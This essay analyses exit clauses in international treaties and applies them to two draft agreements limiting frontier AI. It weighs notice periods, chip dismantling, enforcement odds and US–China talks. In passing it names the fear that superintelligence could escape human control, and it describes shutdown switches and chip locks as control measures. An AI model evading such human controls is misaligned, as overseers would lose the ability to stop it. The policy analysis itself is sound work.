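Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that a state has an even chance of growing strong enough to gain 6 by leaving a treaty. If withdrawal also made it lose 1, it would leave with a net gain of 5, so the right to leave is worth 2.5 to it when it signs. If the loss were 8, it would never leave, and the right would be worth nothing. Its partners can get the stricter clause only if they offer at least 2.5 in other benefits, and they may prefer to give it the easy exit.

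The world coffee agreements fit this argument. According to Koremenos's *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (2019), Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large export quotas during the 1962 negotiations, while African producers, whose output was growing quickly, wanted a flexible arrangement. They settled the dispute by agreeing to a limited term. Later agreements changed the quotas, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2 per cent in 1962 to 30.8 per cent in 1983. Koremenos also thinks it quite likely that the United States would have refused to join an agreement of indefinite length, because it took part to support Latin American economies during the Cold War and did not expect to have that purpose for ever.

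Weak states want exits too, and some evidence suggests that exit clauses exist largely for them. *Insuring the weak*, by Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans, examines international organizations created between 1945 and 2014 and finds exit clauses more often where members decide by majority or weighted vote than where every member has a veto. In the paper's model, a dominant group can adopt policies that take *x* from the weaker members. A weaker member that gains *θ* from belonging and can leave freely will stay only while *x* is no more than *θ*. The dominant group therefore limits what it takes, so the clause protects weaker members even if nobody uses it.

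The two accounts are compatible, since a weak state may demand the clause as insurance and a rising state may demand the same right as an option. Some states also move from one position to the other. Wu (2024) argues that countries which once competed for foreign capital can gain bargaining power and then use the threat of withdrawal to seek better investment treaties. Neither weak nor rising states have much reason to insist that a treaty be hard to leave.

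The Energy Charter Treaty's membership suggests how this selection works. The Western European governments that accepted its 20-year clause expected their companies to be the claimants and eastern governments the defendants. Some were wrong, and Germany later faced an expensive claim over its decision to close its nuclear power stations. The treaty has one of the most burdensome exits in force, but it never fully bound the two largest energy powers that helped to negotiate it. The United States signed the political declaration that preceded the treaty in 1991 but never signed the treaty itself, and Russia signed the treaty but did not ratify it.

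## What the exit rules of two draft AI agreements would do to the leading state

No international agreement limits the development of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models), but researchers have published drafts, two of which set out exit rules in detail. One would run for five years and let a state leave on four months' notice. The other would have no end date and require a state to give up its AI chips before leaving. A determined leading state could leave the five-year agreement about as easily as the United States left the ABM Treaty. The chip requirement would hold such a state only if others could enforce it.

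### Where US–China talks stand in December 2026

The United States and China are discussing the risks of AI but have announced no negotiations on limiting it. They held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026). During President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that month, they agreed to hold another round in November and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026).

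The White House calls these talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The name is misleading because President Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, as *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains. The Chinese statement uses the term "AI". In the draft agreements, superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at every intellectual task.

On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before their release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this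 would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The leaders did not resolve their disputes over AI chips and export controls (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). In public, Xi called for cooperation on AI safety, while Trump opposed global regulation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

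None of this restricts the models that either country may train. It resembles the early steps outlined in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The two governments would begin with joint declarations and secure communication channels, then warn each other of large training runs, and only later negotiate binding limits.

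### The two drafts

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that considers catastrophe the most likely result of building superintelligence with present methods. Their draft would ban training any model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, a limit that several models of 2025 already exceeded. It would also restrict research into more efficient training methods. Anyone with more computing power than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in monitored facilities.

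Finke assumes a similar limit on the computing power used in training, but no general restriction on research. Models could therefore keep improving through better data and algorithms. The parties would be China and the members of NATO.

| | Finke | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Five years | Unlimited |
| Extension rule | Two more years if the parties agree | None needed |
| Exit right | Withdrawal over extraordinary events | Withdrawal over extraordinary events |
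| Notice period | Four months | Twelve months |
| Duties before leaving | None beyond notice | Remove or disable large chip clusters and chip-making equipment |
| Exposure after leaving | No special provision | Sanctions, sabotage or attack if the state pursues superintelligence |
| Who would probably take the blame | Unclear after a lapse, the departing state after a withdrawal | The departing state |

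### Why Finke chose four months

The four-month notice period is meant to protect the departing state, not to restrain it. Finke imagines a state outside the agreement, previously far behind, that obtains enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit and starts building a data centre for them. The parties would want to be free of the limit before this outsider caught up. Finke assumes construction would take about four months, as it did for the fastest frontier data centre so far, rather than the twelve expected for the fastest one planned at gigawatt scale.

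By the same reasoning, the notice period should be even shorter if construction becomes faster. It could be longer if the parties were able to track chips well enough to foresee or prevent an outsider's build-up.

Finke also compares the four-month notice period with those of 86 agreements studied by Koremenos and Nau, where it falls at the 28th percentile. Finke's summary of the NPT gives the notice period as six months, but Article X sets it at three. Four months is therefore one month longer than the notice required by the NPT and New START, and two months shorter than that in the ABM and INF treaties.

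The same summary likens the NPT's terms to those of START, the 1991 US–Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, except for the lengths of the term and the notice period. It omits that their extension rules also differed. Both parties had to agree to extend START, whereas a majority could extend the NPT for everyone. Of the treaties Finke surveys, only the NPT let the other parties extend it over a leading state's objection.

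### What would happen at year five

Under Finke's proposal, a new organization would spend the five years working out the conditions for relaxing the limits. The conditions would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the parties had not agreed on them by the deadline, they could agree to extend the limits for two years. Without an extension, the agreement would end.

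This agreement can be extended only if every party agrees, so a leading state could end it by refusing to extend. The state could also leave earlier by giving notice, but from the 56th month onwards, withdrawing would be no faster than waiting for the term to run out.

Little would restrain a determined leading state in the meantime. Finke assumes that no party can switch off another's data centres, and expects the great powers to comply mainly for the sake of their reputations. Reputation would matter most if states with advanced AI still gained from trading with states that lacked it, which Finke considers uncertain. A state that expected AI to make it far richer and stronger than other states might also expect to need their goodwill less, so its exit cost could fall as its gain from leaving rose. The model at the start does not account for this, because it treats the two as independent.

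However, most of the other parties would be American allies. Schmidt found that a state that leaves a treaty mainly damages its relations with the remaining members, so the United States would have more to lose by leaving than it did when it left two-party treaties with Russia.

A reluctant leader would rather stay in the agreement but could live without it. In year five, the approaching end date would let it ask for more than it could get during the term, as in the worked bargain over arms limits. It would not have to threaten to leave, because the parties would already be negotiating the conditions for relaxing the limit. It could call the proposed conditions too strict and hold out for ones that its own companies were close to meeting. Other governments would struggle to prove that the objection was insincere, so blame for a lapse would be hard to assign.

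AI companies would also have the end of the term in mind. Finke warns that groups trying to influence the renewal decision could focus on that date. If developers spent the final years of the term preparing for a lapse, the parties might have to restrict those preparations too, which would make the agreement harder to enforce.

The others could refuse to make concessions, as Russia and the United States each did when New START's end dates approached. A higher training limit is also an awkward concession, because if the danger is real, it makes every party less safe, including the one that asked for it. Finke provides for only one extension, so after seven years the parties would need a new agreement, as New START's parties did in February 2026.

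#### A majority vote instead

Finke mentions a possible conference where the parties would vote on an extension, and elsewhere suggests letting a chosen group of them approve the move to the next phase. It would be hard to persuade China to accept a simple majority vote, because NATO members would hold all the other votes. Such a vote would also do little to bind the United States, which could leave four months after being outvoted, or on the original end date if it had given notice in time.

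A majority rule would have far more effect without the withdrawal clause. Finke would omit that clause if no outside state had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI. The leader would then have no ordinary right to leave before year five, and a majority vote to extend the agreement would bind it for two more years. Its main alternative would be to break the agreement, which would probably harm it more than a lawful exit would.

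Finke suggests that if an outsider did start to catch up, Article 62 of the Vienna Convention might release the parties because of a fundamental change of circumstances. This seems doubtful, because the article normally covers only changes the parties did not foresee. Negotiators who left out a withdrawal clause because no outsider was close would have considered the possibility that one could catch up.

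### Dismantling before exit

Article XV of the draft by Scher and colleagues would require a departing state to spend its twelve months of notice helping the others certify that it could not develop or run dangerous AI after leaving. It would have to destroy its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips, or move them abroad to a place approved by the agreement's governing council. Article XII would still apply to it after it left. If credible evidence showed that it was trying to build superintelligence, the parties could impose sanctions, sabotage its computers, seize its chips or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres.

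The paper acknowledges that requiring a state to dismantle equipment when it leaves goes beyond the withdrawal terms in the earlier treaties it reviewed. North Korea left the NPT with its nuclear facilities intact. A state that leaves the Energy Charter Treaty can still face claims for money under the survival clause, but it keeps its power stations and oil fields. Dismantling would remove the equipment that makes leaving an AI agreement worthwhile, so a state would lose more by leaving and also gain less.

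A state that wanted to leave to build superintelligence would have no reason to comply. It could give notice and keep its chips. That would break the agreement, and the state's losses would depend on how the other members could respond.

A small calculation, with illustrative numbers, shows how much depends on enforcement. Suppose that leaving costs a state 5 in any case. If it keeps its chips, it gains *G*. If the others force it to dismantle them, it gains nothing and loses another 20, the value of the ordinary AI services that the agreement had allowed it to run. If the probability of enforcement is *p*, leaving is worth

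(1 − *p*)*G* − 20*p* − 5.

The state stays if this is negative, which means that *p* must be greater than (*G* − 5) / (*G* + 20).

| Gain from leaving with its chips | Chance of enforcement needed to keep the state in |
|---|---|
| 8 | 11 per cent |
| 40 | 58 per cent |
| 400 | 94 per cent |

A state with little to gain from leaving would stay even if enforcement were doubtful. But supporters of an AI agreement worry most about a government that expects an enormous advantage from superintelligence, and enforcement would have to be almost certain to keep that government in.

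### Who could enforce it against the United States

Scher and colleagues' precedents for protective action were all directed at weaker states. They include the Stuxnet computer attack on Iran's uranium centrifuges, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. Their precedent for acting against a state that has left a treaty is the UN sanctions regime on North Korea, which they concede did not stop its weapons programme.

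An attack on American data centres would be far more dangerous for the attacker. Under Article XII, the parties would promise not to treat a justified protective action as a provocation and not to retaliate. After withdrawing, the United States would no longer be bound by that promise and would still have nuclear weapons.

Cutting off the supply of chips would be a safer form of pressure. According to MIRI's *Summary*, Nvidia designs most AI chips and TSMC makes them, using machines that only ASML produces. Nvidia is American, but TSMC is Taiwanese and ASML is Dutch, so other governments could interrupt the supply. But the United States would still have the chips it had already installed, and a shortage of new ones would take time to have an effect. Taiwan and the Netherlands also rely on American military support. To interrupt the supply, they would have to side with China against the United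 States on a question both powers considered vital.

#### A departing member's veto

The draft's governing body, the Executive Council, would at first have only two members, the United States and China, and would act by consensus. Article XV does not suspend a member's vote after it gives notice of withdrawal. If the United States gave notice, it could therefore spend its last twelve months in the agreement blocking any special inspection of a suspected site on its own territory, rejecting any proposed destination for its chips, and preventing the council from finding that it had broken the agreement.

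China could still gather evidence and act on it. Routine inspections of declared facilities would continue, and China could use satellites and its intelligence services. Any party could take protective action without the council's permission, because the council would review it only afterwards. But a state that acted alone, without a council finding, would have a harder time persuading others to join in.

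An earlier version of the draft, If Anyone Builds It's *Article XV*, has almost the same terms but lets a central international agency approve where the chips go. Scher and colleagues moved that power to the council, explaining that their division of authority reflects the strength of the two countries. The change probably makes the agreement easier for a leading state to accept, but it also makes the exit terms easier for that state to obstruct.

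#### Switches and locks

Some technical measures could make enforcement less dependent on force. Scher and colleagues suggest that American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's chip clusters that would let either side permanently shut down the other's. New chips could instead carry locks that need regular approval from several governments, so a departing state's chips would stop working if the others withheld approval. The parties could also place important data centres in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy them.

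If such measures worked, the chance of enforcement might come close to the 94 per cent in the table. They would also make each country vulnerable to the other while both were still members. For example, China could threaten to shut down American chips during a crisis over Taiwan. The country that relied more on its chips would have more to fear. The draft includes none of these measures.

### What a reluctant leader could demand without an end date

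The MIRI draft has no end date, so a leading state could not demand concessions for an extension. The parties would hold a review conference every three years, but the conference could not end the agreement. A threat to withdraw would have little effect if the other parties expected that they could enforce the dismantling. A leading state that would rather stay would therefore lack the advantage that Finke's proposal would give it at year five.

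The leader would have another source of leverage, however, because the limits would need regular adjustment. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed to reach a given capability to a third each year. At that rate, a model trained five years from now under an unchanged limit would match one that takes 243 times as many operations to train today. The draft would restrict the research behind this progress, but its authors expect some might continue, and the council would then have to lower the limit.

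The head of the agreement's technical body could lower the limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would expire after thirty days without the council's approval. The United States or China could therefore ask for something in return for its consent. If either refused, the agreement would continue, but the limit would gradually loosen. So an agreement that never needs renewal can still depend on a leading state's repeated consent.

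### Whether a leading state would sign

If Meyer is right, a state that expects to grow more powerful will accept a treaty that is hard to leave only in return for other benefits. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American technological lead among the drawbacks of their proposal. Trump would probably object to that loss. When he agreed to the incident channel in September 2026, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*).

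The draft does offer a leading state a veto over the main decisions, and only parties to it could lawfully own large numbers of AI chips. Companies could keep using the models they had already trained, but nobody could train a new one on the same scale. This might preserve part of the American lead for some time, much as the Washington Naval Treaty preserved the lead of the British and American fleets.

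Its authors do not expect governments to sign until they are much more worried about superintelligence. A government as worried as that would have little wish to leave. The exit terms would matter more for its successors, who might be less afraid or more confident in their own companies. The administration that signed the ABM Treaty wanted it to last, but a later one wanted to leave. A worried government could even favour harsh exit terms because they would bind its successors.

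### What four or twelve months could mean for AI

If AI improves quickly, its capabilities can change a lot even during a short notice period. One measure of progress is a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. If time horizons doubled every 3.6 months, a rate chosen only for illustration, they would grow by a factor of 2^(*m*/3.6) over *m* months.

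At that pace they would grow by a factor of about 2.2 in four months and tenfold in twelve. If the best models began at 20 hours, they would reach about 43 hours after four months and 200 hours, or five working weeks, after twelve. Actual progress could be faster or slower.

These figures describe development without limits. Under both drafts, the limits would stay in force until the notice period ended, so a state that obeyed them would make less progress than this while it waited. Under Finke's proposal, it could still improve its algorithms and might be allowed to build data centres for use after its exit, much as Japan designed its battleships before the naval limits ended. The MIRI draft would restrict research on algorithms and have inspectors monitor the chips.

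The full tenfold rise matters if a state stops complying on the day it gives notice. The United States did this in 2019, when it suspended the INF Treaty over Russia's alleged violation. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention allows a similar suspension in a treaty with many parties, if one party's material breach radically changes the position of all the others. A leading state that accused China of running a secret AI project could use this argument to suspend its obligations without waiting out either draft's notice period.

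#### Notice compared with the American lead

The notice periods are similar in length to the American lead over China. Finke cites a 2026 estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, that Chinese models had lagged behind the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Epoch's figure is an average over several years, so the gap in December 2026 could be larger or smaller. At the pace assumed above, a seven-month lead corresponds to a time horizon almost four times as long.

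The table starts with an American lead of seven months. It assumes that a country that ignores the limits advances at full speed, while one that observes them makes no progress.

| During the notice period | After four months | After twelve months |
|---|---|---|
| Both observe the limits | United States 7 months ahead | United States 7 months ahead |
| Only China ignores them | United States 3 months ahead | China 5 months ahead |
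| Only the United States ignores them | United States 11 months ahead | United States 19 months ahead |

If inspectors can confirm that both countries are complying, a longer notice period harms neither and gives diplomats more time. North Korea's three months of notice in 1993 were enough to start talks that kept it in the NPT for almost ten years. If inspection fails, a longer period gives a country that cheats more time to gain on one that complies. A leading state that distrusted the inspectors would have good reason to reject a twelve-month notice period, because it could lose its entire lead in that time.

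The two notice periods also reflect different plans for dealing with an outsider. Under a twelve-month rule, a party that gave notice when an outsider began a four-month construction project would remain bound for eight months after the outsider had finished. Finke avoids this by letting the parties leave quickly and race. Scher and colleagues would instead have the parties stop the outsider with export controls, sanctions and, if necessary, force. They expect that if the United States and China both paused, the next closest country would probably need a couple of years to catch up, and they note that satellites can detect large data centres. If they are right on both points, the parties could accept a slower exit.

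### Why a leader might stay anyway

All of this assumes a leading state would gain by leaving. It might not if it feared the technology and expected its rivals to resume development too. Scher and colleagues warn that one country's withdrawal could lead others to follow. Winning the race would be worthless to a government that expected superintelligence to escape human control whoever built it. Suppose a leader would gain 40 and lose 5 by leaving, and would lose 1,000 in a catastrophe. It would stay if it thought leaving would raise the chance of a catastrophe by more than 3.5 percentage points.

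Fear of superintelligence is a strong reason to think that an agreement could last, whatever its exit clause says, but it can also push a state out. Scher and colleagues recognize that leaders might weigh the risk of a rival's secret project against the risk of scrapping the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. A government that considered the technology dangerous mainly in other people's hands might choose to build it first. Reliable inspection would reassure such a government more than a longer notice period would.

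The leading state could also fall behind. A five-year term is more than eight times as long as a seven-month lead, so China might be ahead when Finke's agreement came up for extension, which would give it the stronger bargaining position. An American government that took this possibility seriously might prefer an agreement with no end date, or accept terms that make withdrawal harder to bind China as well. Uncertainty about who will lead could make strict terms easier to negotiate than Meyer's argument implies. This effect would be weaker if the United States expected its companies and its supply of chips to keep it ahead.

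Negotiators would probably change the terms of both drafts. Scher and colleagues call many of their numbers guesses and admit that effective barriers to withdrawal are hard to create. Finke does not say what should happen if the other parties reject a state's reasons for leaving. Under the MIRI draft, as under the NPT, a state decides for itself whether extraordinary events have occurred, so a leader could start its notice period by citing almost any advance in a rival's AI.
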